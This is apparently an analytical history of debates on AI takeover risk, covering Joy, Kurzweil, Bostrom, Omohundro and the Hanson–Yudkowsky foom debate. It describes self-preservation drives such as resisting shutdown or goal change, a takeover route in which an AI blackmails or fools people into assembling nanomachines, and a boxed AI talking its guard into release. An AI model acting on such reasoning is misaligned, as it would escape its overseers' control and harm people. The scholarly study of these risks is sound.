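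Joy rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield powerful enough to work could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He proposed relinquishment instead: giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His favorite precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. To verify compliance, he wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, including of commercial laboratories and computer networks, and a code of conduct that would oblige scientists to report violations. He admitted that this would reduce privacy a good deal, and that dangerous work is much harder to separate from ordinary business in these fields than in nuclear weapons.

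The essay appeared in Wired. The reporter Markoff (2000) wrote that Joy had broken ranks with a usually optimistic and self-satisfied industry. In a reply, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home, pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and each side looked forward to being proved right.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about much of the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil says people always accuse him of optimism, yet Joy quotes his estimate that humanity had only "a better than even chance of making it through".

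Kurzweil argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it is where the gradual miniaturisation of everything from electronics to medical devices leads. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop it, and even that would probably fail. Research would continue underground, and the responsible scientists who might have developed defences would lack the tools. Broad bans would also prolong disease and poverty. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. (He made exceptions for defensive machines and for probes sent to other solar systems.)

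Kurzweil proposed defences for each technology in the order he expected it to become dangerous. He expected engineered viruses first, and wanted tens of billions of dollars a year for defence against them, faster approval of new medicines, general-purpose antiviral drugs, and random blood tests around the world to detect unknown infections. He expected replicators next. A safe replicator would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, which could refuse to send them. Since a determined enemy could build replicators without this restriction, he also wanted defensive nanorobots much like Drexler's active shields, and thought these would eventually have to copy themselves too. In one scenario, hostile replicators spread thinly around the planet before they start multiplying rapidly, and the defenders then have about ninety minutes to respond.

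Joy objected that such shields might turn on us. Kurzweil answered that the human immune system sometimes does the same, and nobody would choose to live without one. He also drew some comfort from computer viruses, which the largely unregulated software industry had kept to the level of a nuisance. The comparison is only mildly encouraging, because the industry could survive each attack and learn from it, while nobody would be left to learn from a replicator that consumed the biosphere.

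### Defence against AI

Kurzweil expected strong AI, his term for AI at or above the human level, to help defend against replicators. "Assuming it's on our side," says another character in the book, and Kurzweil's character agrees. Kurzweil had no comparable defence against the AI itself. He mentioned Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly, but thought no technical method could guarantee success, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around restrictions designed by a lesser one.

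Kurzweil relied mainly on the way AI would develop to give it widely shared human values. Many separate projects would produce it in small steps, each of which would have to succeed in an open market, and he thought this would do more to instil those values than secret government programmes could. He also thought people should promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own societies so that the machines would pick them up, though he acknowledged that this was vague.

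In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, found Kurzweil's treatment of the dangers of AI inadequate. He noted that the book's section on dangers describes scenarios for genetic engineering and nanorobots but none for AI. To the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, he replied, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get AI first. Without regulation, he argued, the gap in intelligence between some people and others might become wider than the gap between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts.

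Kurzweil answered worries about inequality by saying that the technology would soon be almost free. By his own figures for the 2030s, though, someone who always got it a year late would have about a fifth of the power others had.

Hibbard also noted that "us" could equally describe the people who build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody proposes leaving those to an open market. Kurzweil didn't trust openness everywhere either. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so the two opponents evidently agreed on relinquishment when the knowledge was specific and the danger obvious.

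Hibbard's best point was that a more intelligent machine will get around our safeguards only if it wants to, so designers should aim to build machines that don't want to. He proposed regulation for everyone and well-behaved AIs to help find and eliminate badly behaved ones, much as Kurzweil proposed good nanorobots to fight bad ones. Hibbard's argument doesn't explain how to give a machine the right motives or check that it has them. But it identifies a problem that engineers can work on, while Kurzweil's argument for the market leaves them little to do.

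The market argument is also weak against Kaczynski's scenario, in which people lose control through a series of steps they accept willingly, because each new machine makes better decisions than the last. Buyers can reject a machine that serves them badly, but they have much less reason to reject one that serves them well and leaves them slightly more dependent.

### Who decides in a merged mind

Nineteen years after the book, Kurzweil (2024) wrote more about technical safety in *The Promise and Peril of AI*. He wrote that people would be unable to fully understand most decisions by a superintelligent AI, and he praised research on getting AI systems to reveal all the relevant information they have. He warned that an arms race could lead countries to neglect safety. He still called market acceptance a hopeful argument and maintained that AI will reflect our values because "in an important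 sense" it will be us. But he asked where human decision-making will be once our own thoughts are largely nonbiological. He concluded that the distinction between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on, and that we should focus on making AI systems safe and aligned with human wellbeing.

A good test of the merger argument is whether human aims could survive in a merged mind if machinery did nearly all the thinking. A small part of a mind can direct a much larger part. Thirst, for example, is a fairly simple signal, yet it can set a whole brain to work on finding water. Moravec relied on this principle to keep his robot companies within the law. The biological brain might direct a merged mind in the same way, and human aims could then survive.

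For that to work, the machine part must not mislead the person. Say a woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad. Her implants find the options, predict how she would feel about each, and present the best three. She makes the final choice, but whoever designed the ranking has largely determined it, and she can't check the ranking without using the implants.

Speed adds to the difficulty. Kurzweil put electronic circuits at more than a million times the speed of the brain's, so in the second that the machine part spent waiting for her approval, it could have done work that would take a brain more than eleven days. She could make it wait, but her competitors might let theirs go ahead. Kurzweil also warned that a government, an extremist group or a clever individual might use nanorobots to influence or even control people's thoughts, and he expected the authorities to have legitimate reasons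 to monitor software in people's brains. An AI that wanted power could use the same connections.

So merger lets human aims guide the result only if the machine part already serves them reliably, which is the problem merger was supposed to remove. The merger also has to happen early enough. In 2005 Kurzweil expected software to run in people's bodies and brains during the 2020s, before or around the time AI reached human level. In 2024 he expected people to begin adding machinery to their decision-making only in the 2030s, after his date for human-level AI.

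## How the single-agent account took shape, 1996–2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky started out at least as hopeful as Kurzweil. In 1996, when he was about seventeen, he wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity". In its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) reposted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he asks what happens if computers double in speed every two years and AIs running on those computers start doing the research. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, so the whole series would be over within four years. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen as soon as possible.

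Yudkowsky first worried about extinction because of nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of several memoirs of his early mistakes, he describes a debate in 1997 or 1998 with fellow enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology, for instance with unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that offence had beaten defence since 1945. By the end of the argument he had realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to continue with his existing plan.

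In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build such an AI. Until then he had assumed that a clever enough mind would work out for itself what was right. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the memoirs, dates his full-time work on how to give an AI a morality to 2000. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, so these texts are evidence of where his ideas came from, not of what he thinks now.

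### Dates from Moravec

Bostrom began with computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he took Moravec's retina-based figure of 10^14 operations per second as his low estimate of the brain's computing power. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputer would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec gave a later date, the 2020s, because he was estimating when cheap machines would be powerful enough.

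The low forecast was right about the hardware. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second and that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He had guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's methods by about 2012 for programmers to copy them. By March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

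The 2005 postscript mentions uploading as another route to superintelligence. An upload on a fast computer would think like the original person, only faster, and somebody might then improve its design. Hanson had imagined the same technology filling an economy with workers. In his note on singletons, Bostrom imagines one upload that becomes superintelligent and takes over the world.

His definition matters as much as his dates. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an "intellect" much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A network of computers can qualify, but he excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Miller and Drexler had called human society the most intelligent system known. Bostrom's definition doesn't contradict them on the facts, but a reader who starts from it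 will look for one integrated mind and may never ask what a market full of brilliant programs could do.

### From a computer to the physical world

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a plan for an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. Its default case is a single "seed" AI designed for self-improvement. The seed becomes superintelligent, develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route, and then has nearly absolute physical power, whether or not it chooses to use it. Drexler endorsed the book, writing that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

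Part of Yudkowsky's case for planning around a sudden takeoff is an engineer's caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a designer of friendly AI should assume a takeoff of weeks or hours, and an AI that has its own nanotechnology and no need to bargain with anyone. This is sensible design, but it isn't evidence that such a takeoff will happen. Yudkowsky says he also considers this scenario the most likely, because self-improvement feeds on itself, and he refers readers to a companion work for the details.

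He lists as cautious the assumptions that there will be many AIs with different goals and that any one AI could do severe damage. He puts a lone AI among the incautious assumptions. So in 2001 he forecast a single agent but treated many AIs as the harder case to design for.

A mind in a computer also needs some way to act on matter, and for this Yudkowsky used Drexler's nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he had in draft by August 2006, describes one route:

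1. The AI works out how to predict the shape into which any protein will fold.
2. It designs proteins that will assemble into a crude machine, and emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make such things to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive by courier.
4. The crude machine takes its instructions from sound, through a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still.

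He guessed that this might take a week. At the millionfold speed-up Drexler had used for electronic brains, a week is about 19,000 years of thinking.

This answers Hanson's main complaint about Drexler, that nothing explained why the first assembler should arrive suddenly. In Yudkowsky's version it arrives suddenly because an AI on ordinary computers is in a hurry to build it. The weak step is the work in the beaker, because couriers and chemistry are slow however fast the AI thinks. If the first twenty designs fail for reasons nobody could have predicted, the week becomes several months. (DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020 and no assembler followed, though Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could also invent the machines.) He offered the route only as one he had thought of himself, and said that a smarter mind would find a better one. That may well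 be true, but it also means that chemical objections to this route can't refute the general claim.

Yudkowsky found Moravec's curve less useful. He pictured a falling line, the intelligence that researchers need to build an AI, coming down towards the cleverest existing project. The usual picture is of computing power rising until it crosses the level of the human brain. More computing power makes an AI easier to build but not easier to keep friendly. With enough of it, he thought, any good hacker might build one, or somebody might do so by accident. Bostrom used the hardware trend to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, while Yudkowsky saw it as a reason to hurry. He also rejected Joy's call to relinquish the technology, because a ban wouldn't stop chips from improving and would leave AI to whoever ignored the ban.

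### One AI for the whole solar system

*Creating Friendly AI* does consider a world of many AIs, which Yudkowsky took from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where uploaded people live in separate self-governing communities called polises. In this scenario, each new AI becomes the operating system of another polis. Most of the AIs are good, but eventually an aggressor turns up and swallows everyone who lacks perfect defences. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. But if defences were perfect, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could break in.

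Yudkowsky therefore thought a friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would make killing or harming someone without their consent as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but otherwise let people do as they liked. He answered the Extropians' distrust of central power by arguing that humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that a designed mind need not have this tendency.

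The card argument is stronger than it looks. If each new AI has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor passes 50 per cent at the 69th AI and 95 per cent at about the 300th. But the argument assumes that an aggressor can beat all the others. Moravec's law-abiding companies were supposed to gang up on an outlaw, and older AIs would have had longer to grow. Whether they would win depends on whether attack beats defence at the limits of technology, which Yudkowsky admits could go either way. The Sysop is also drawn from the same deck, and that single draw is a good bet if the chance of an aggressor is 1 per cent but a terrible one if it is 50, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

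In a footnote, Yudkowsky addresses runaway copying, a problem he traces to *Engines of Creation* and which is central to Hanson's economy. Left alone, he says, humanity might clone itself into poverty within seconds. He would divide the solar system among the six billion people then alive and require anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen enough matter to live on. Governments would have to inspect every computer to enforce Hanson's minimum wage for copies, but a Sysop would not have this difficulty because it would be every computer.

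### Paperclips and chess robots

By 2003 Bostrom had put together most of the finished account. In the notes to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he cites Moravec and Kurzweil for the chance of superintelligence within a few decades, Drexler for what it could build, and Yudkowsky for friendliness. He also cites Yudkowsky for a test of Vinge's locked-house scenario, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation and persuaded the person guarding him to let him out.

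The paper's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. None of the four futurists had written about a machine like this. A well-meaning team gave it this goal by mistake. The machine won't correct the mistake later, because it can see that it would make fewer paperclips if it came to want something else. Bostrom thought the same reasoning would keep a friendly AI friendly.

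Bostrom says less about why there should be only one such machine. He thinks reaching human-level AI is much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days, and the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival. He notes that artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers because they are easy to copy, which is how Hanson's story begins. But he adds, without explaining why, that efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into a single mind.

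Like the young Yudkowsky, Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, which combine to 44 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, so the total risk stays at 30 per cent. This order loses its advantage if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above 44 per cent. Bostrom recommended going "as soon as possible" but "with great care", and did not say what to do when speed and care conflict.

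Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, generalised the paperclip example in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He asked what harm could come from a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If it plans well enough, it will predict that it can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, to make copies of itself, and to acquire more computers, energy and money, all of which help it win. These "drives", as he called them, follow from planning itself and don't have to be programmed. He expected them in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers deliberately counteract them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) made this one of its two main theses about artificial agents, under the name instrumental convergence.

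Omohundro drew on economics, particularly rational choice theory, and needed little from the futurists. Moravec had already concluded, for a different reason, that machines would protect their goals. His Exes guard their basic principles because those that don't will disappear, but this selection requires a large population and a long time. Omohundro's chess robot guards its goal from the start, even without competitors.

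Omohundro's argument applies to systems that weigh the long-term effects of their actions on the whole world. It applies much less to a program that only has to win one game and then stop. It also doesn't depend on how many robots there are. A thousand equally matched chess robots would all seek more computers, but each might find it easier to buy them than to fight for them. The argument explains why a machine might seek control, but the claim that it could take control needs separate support.

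The Singularity Institute changed along with its founder. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky regrets not saying "Stop" in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of friendliness. He attributes this largely to wanting to be able to say that he was ready to start coding. After finishing his chapter on global risk, he asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the institute's aim as preventing a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They credit Good with the idea of such an explosion, and their summary mentions Kurzweil only as someone who calls it by another name.

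### The case against competition

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that even if no AI gets far enough ahead to take over, the outcome might be just as bad. He starts from Hanson's uploads, cites Moravec on the future ecology of minds, and asks how competition would affect the competitors. He had circulated a draft by May 2001, and he thanks Hanson for comments.

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads outsource their abilities. One of them stops doing arithmetic and rents an arithmetic module for its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. In the end the economy may consist of modules trading with one another, cleverer and richer than anything today but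 with no conscious beings. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society. It looks much like the software market that Miller and Drexler had recommended, but with no conscious customers.

In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, friendship, art and sport disappear because they take time away from work, and what remains is repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

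Bostrom explains why the gentler world we are used to is poor evidence about the future. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Hardly any men do, because our desires evolved under other conditions and haven't caught up. Selection among fast-copying uploads would soon bring desires into line with reproductive success, and no welfare system could keep up with the uploads' numbers. Even if humanity spread in every direction at the speed of light, Bostrom reckons its resources would grow only with the square of time, while a population of copies can keep doubling.

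Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play would survive as a form of display, like the peacock's tail. First, much natural display exists to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Second, a bank already prefers financial statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and future minds might let an auditor inspect them directly. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the contests between chiefs in which the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

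That leaves deliberate control. One option is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, but Bostrom thinks it is too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The other is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind we value. A single country that did this would be less productive than its neighbours and would eventually lose out to them, or would drop the policy to avoid that. So only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could make the policy last.

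### Testing the argument

The argument holds only if the things we value are a competitive disadvantage. *Technology will destroy human nature*, a later essay on the same theme, takes as its model a laboratory example of competition stripping away whatever it doesn't reward. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in test tubes with everything it needed to copy itself. Shorter strands copied faster, and after many rounds the surviving strands had lost most of the original RNA, including the parts that would have let them infect a cell. Only copying speed mattered in the test tube, but an economy also rewards judgement, trust and invention, which may depend on some of the same capacities as humour and curiosity. Hanson, too, expected leisure to survive where it kept uploads productive.

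Whether selection would eliminate consciousness is even harder to judge. Bostrom gives no argument that a cluster of efficient modules would lack it, and if every mind able to plan and reflect is conscious, selection can't remove consciousness without removing something useful. He says there is no strong reason for or against treating these scenarios as the default. That is enough to undermine confidence that evolution will benefit us, which was his stated aim, but not enough to predict that they will happen.

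A group that loses to faster-growing rivals may die out, or it may only own a shrinking share of total wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows at 5 per cent a year, while the other spends something on music and grows at 4 per cent. After 500 years the second group owns less than 1 per cent of the total, but is more than 300 million times richer than when it started. Bostrom recognises this distinction, but replies that a shrinking share would still be a disaster, because the efficient group would use up stars and planets that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that a small group could protect its property indefinitely against much stronger neighbours. This second worry is more serious for people alive at the time, and it also applies to Moravec's pensioners.

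The last step, that only a singleton can help, is partly true by definition. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that enforces itself, so any lasting treaty among many states to tax outsourcing would qualify. His argument is therefore a case for worldwide coordination, but not for one machine or one government in particular. It also has no bearing on whether an AI will in fact take over. It did make the many-actor worlds less reassuring, because anyone who had hoped that competition would keep AI in check now had to explain what would restrain the competition.

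The same problem would arise inside the singleton meant to solve it, because officials, factions and programs would still compete for influence, and those who cared only about winning would have an advantage. Bostrom recognizes this and requires the singleton to control its internal evolution so well that no challenge to its constitution can arise. In his note on singletons, he suggests that surveillance and mind control might make one perpetually stable. A regime with those tools could protect music and friendship for as long as it wanted, but it could also protect itself from everyone who came to regret setting it up. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should be working towards a singleton yet.

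## Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008–2013

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both treated Hanson's economy of copies as a danger that some central power should prevent. Hanson answered at length in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky were both writing for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Between June and December they argued there about whether a single AI could suddenly take over the world. They called such a sudden takeoff "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, later collected the posts in a free e-book of about 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

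Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and transform the world, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, in perhaps two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. Their biggest disagreement was about the chance that one such AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. If the chance was above 10 per cent, Yudkowsky's work was urgent even if such a takeoff probably wouldn't happen.

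### Could one project outgrow the world?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools that help to make better tools. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson thought the nearest real example of an attempt at rapid self-improvement was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team to pursue it, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a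 few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky hadn't yet set out his own argument in one place, so Hanson wrote a version for him in "AI Go Foom". In this version, an AI should improve faster than people because it can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. Whatever grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts, and if the difference in growth rates is large enough, the AI might win within days. In a hurried reply, Yudkowsky said he pictured the growth slightly differently, with an AI's ability staying flat below some threshold and exploding above it.

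Yudkowsky took the threshold from nuclear physics. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The number k is how many further splits each split causes on average. At a k of 1.0006, the neutrons doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, they would have levelled off. For a self-improving system, k is roughly how much further improvement each improvement causes.

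Yudkowsky used an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, to show what happens below the threshold. Suppose someone runs it on its own code and it becomes 20 per cent faster. It then has time to find a few more savings, which bring the gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8, but never past 25. He argued that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, were like this. They made it easier to type up ideas, but the hard part of having ideas still happened in the brain, which the tools didn't improve. Engelbart's team also made only a small part of the progress it depended on. If a team produces 1 per cent of the advances it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent.

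The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall, but wasn't sure that he had answered the argument from Engelbart. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Haggstrom 2013), he supposes that writing takes up 2 per cent of research and that the thinking an AI could do takes up 90. He asks whether the AI's feedback loop would also stall once the other 10 per cent became the bottleneck. On simple arithmetic it would, because even if the thinking took no time at all, research would go only ten times faster and then stop accelerating. A clever AI might find ways to speed up the last tenth too, which a word processor can't do, but some of that tenth is spent waiting for experiments and chip factories.

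"Total Nano Domination" is Yudkowsky's attempt to deal with the last tenth. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose methods he couldn't improve. A group with Drexler's full nanotechnology could make its own chips and solar cells from whatever atoms were around, so its improvements would compound within the group. Yudkowsky admitted that nanotechnology had so far developed much as computing did, in many laboratories that relied on one another, and that a small lead in it might not be enough to take over the world. But he argued that the leader could use a small lead to make a vast number of computers, run minds on them, and use those minds to get further ahead of everyone else.

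Hanson's answer, "Dreams of Autarky", came mostly from an essay he had written in 1999. He thought futurists were too fond of autarky, or self-sufficiency. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed, and people still imagine the future that way, although the economy has become steadily more interdependent. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet few people want to build one there. Drexler's universal factory would need to combine control over atoms with complete automation, from quality control to waste disposal, in one device. Hanson put an AI that outgrows the rest of the world by itself in the same category.

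This is a strong reason to doubt that any project will be self-sufficient early on. It is a weaker argument against a project that buys chips and power like everybody else while keeping its best software secret. Such a project would still depend on its suppliers, but they might not know what they were helping to build.

### A few insights or thousands of details

EURISKO, the program that had won the Traveller championships, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. Yudkowsky wrote that it was more recursive than evolution or the human brain, yet it still stopped improving. He thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, decided that it lacked knowledge and went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-made collection of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky thought Lenat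 was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. Both explanations are consistent with EURISKO's failure to keep improving.

Yudkowsky had better evidence in the human brain. By his figures, people and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, but their abilities differ enormously. He guessed that one improvement had led to another, with better understanding of others perhaps leading to language, then to politics, and then to selection for outwitting rivals. On this account, evolution was working at its usual speed but had reached a series of steps that each made the next one easier. He expected something similar in AI. Programmers with a few insights into intelligence might suddenly move ahead of those without them, and the AI would improve suddenly again once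 it could do AI research itself.

Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, with probably a few very broad ones and many narrow ones, and that most useful work depends on the narrow ones. In his account of the 2011 live debate, quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), he thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation in the design of minds powerful enough to take that team from tiny to world-dominating within weeks.

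The chimpanzee comparison shows that a fairly small redesign can eventually have enormous effects. Yet a person raised alone on an island wouldn't invent calculus, or even farming. Most of what people can do and chimpanzees can't comes from knowledge that thousands of generations collected and passed on, which is much closer to Hanson's picture. But a better design may be what allowed that knowledge to build up. If so, the question for AI is how quickly a better-designed machine could acquire the knowledge, and a machine that could read everything people have written would have a long head start on the first humans.

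### Would rivals get the improvements too?

Hanson thought the size of a lead depended mostly on how easily information leaks. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. Farming and industry spread by imitation, so the first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads. Rival AI projects would be people, firms and machines in one economy, and he saw no reason why discoveries would stay within the project that made them.

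Hanson listed about fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For example, a lead should be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if rivals use the same standards or need parts from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several, including how different the competitors' designs are and how quickly each one's output feeds back into its own improvement. This is the closest they came to a common framework. But neither put numbers on the items, so the list could support a prediction of either a large lead or a small one.

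Yudkowsky expected less sharing than Hanson did. Engelbart had been happy to show the mouse to fellow scientists, but projects with different values, competing for an enormous prize, would have good reason to keep their work secret. Shulman, who contributed guest posts, pointed out that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months or longer. Hanson replied that he had never claimed secrets were impossible, only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely right, but the leaks may still be too slow, because six months is a very long time to keep a secret in an economy that doubles every few weeks. A commenter on the 2011 debate made the same point about the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

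Yudkowsky also argued that AIs could leave humanity behind even if they kept no secrets and traded improvements with one another, because a human can't install a better version of part of the brain. The whole population of AIs could pull ahead of humans together, as humans did of chimpanzees, without any one AI getting ahead of the others. Hanson asked why an unfriendly AI in such a world would make war on people when it could trade with them. They didn't settle this, but the weak position of Moravec's pensioners suggests that trade protects people only while they have something to offer.

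### History or mechanism

Hanson expected the next great change to resemble earlier ones, and he used his growth modes to estimate its speed roughly. Yudkowsky thought the earlier changes were the wrong kind of evidence. In June 2008 he had divided history into two levels. The object level is whatever evolution or people design, such as cats or bridges. The meta level is the process that does the designing. Cats are far more complicated than natural selection, but they don't change how it works. People invented writing and science with much the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving machine would be the first designer that could rewrite all of itself, so growth curves from a time when the designer stayed nearly fixed would be a poor guide to it.

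Hanson tested the idea that changes to the design process matter most. If it were true, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He didn't think the record fit this pattern. Farming sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and writing can hardly have caused that speedup, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which were possible only once the economy was large and dense enough.

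Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never meant his theory to predict growth rates. He argued that counting people or output doesn't measure how good designs are. For example, a new kind of wolf that used 10 per cent more energy but hunted 20 per cent better would replace the old wolves, but there might be fewer wolves afterwards. He thought farming mattered because its surpluses supported specialists and its trade led to written records, and both made later invention faster. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to.

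Yudkowsky thought the best anyone could do with unprecedented events was to reason about causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favoured one side, such as that chips would improve faster if engineers thought a million times faster. He criticised Kurzweil for extending his price curves well past the point where $1,000 buys as much computing power as a billion human brains, as though minds with that much computing power would design chips no faster than people do.

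In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson objected to the choice between reasoning from deep causes and making shallow comparisons. He argued that every way of reasoning leaves out some details. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length and weight, but to guess when powered hammers will replace it, one needs the cost of each. He relied on the economics of growth because thousands of researchers had applied its concepts to many cases over decades, while hardly anyone but Yudkowsky had used Yudkowsky's concepts. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who grouped brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading had already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion.

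Hanson did change Yudkowsky's mind on one point, how economists treat new discoveries. Yudkowsky had written that they treat discoveries as supplied by scientists from outside the model, and he challenged readers to correct him if he was wrong. Hanson and a commenter pointed him to a large literature on where growth-producing ideas come from, which he went to read after withdrawing the remark.

Readers divided along similar lines. Haggstrom was not much convinced by Hanson's extrapolation, which relied on so few transitions and barely explained why the pattern should continue. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that observation teaches us more than imagination. A later reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, acknowledges that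 past cases help correct known biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but questions whether they can tell us much in general.

Yudkowsky's causal reasoning makes a good case that progress would speed up, but it is much less useful for predicting who would benefit. Even if engineers became a million times faster, that would be no reason to expect one project to own all the fast engineers. Hanson's evidence about how inventions spread is more relevant to that question, although it comes from a world where progress was slower.

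### Millions of loyal copies

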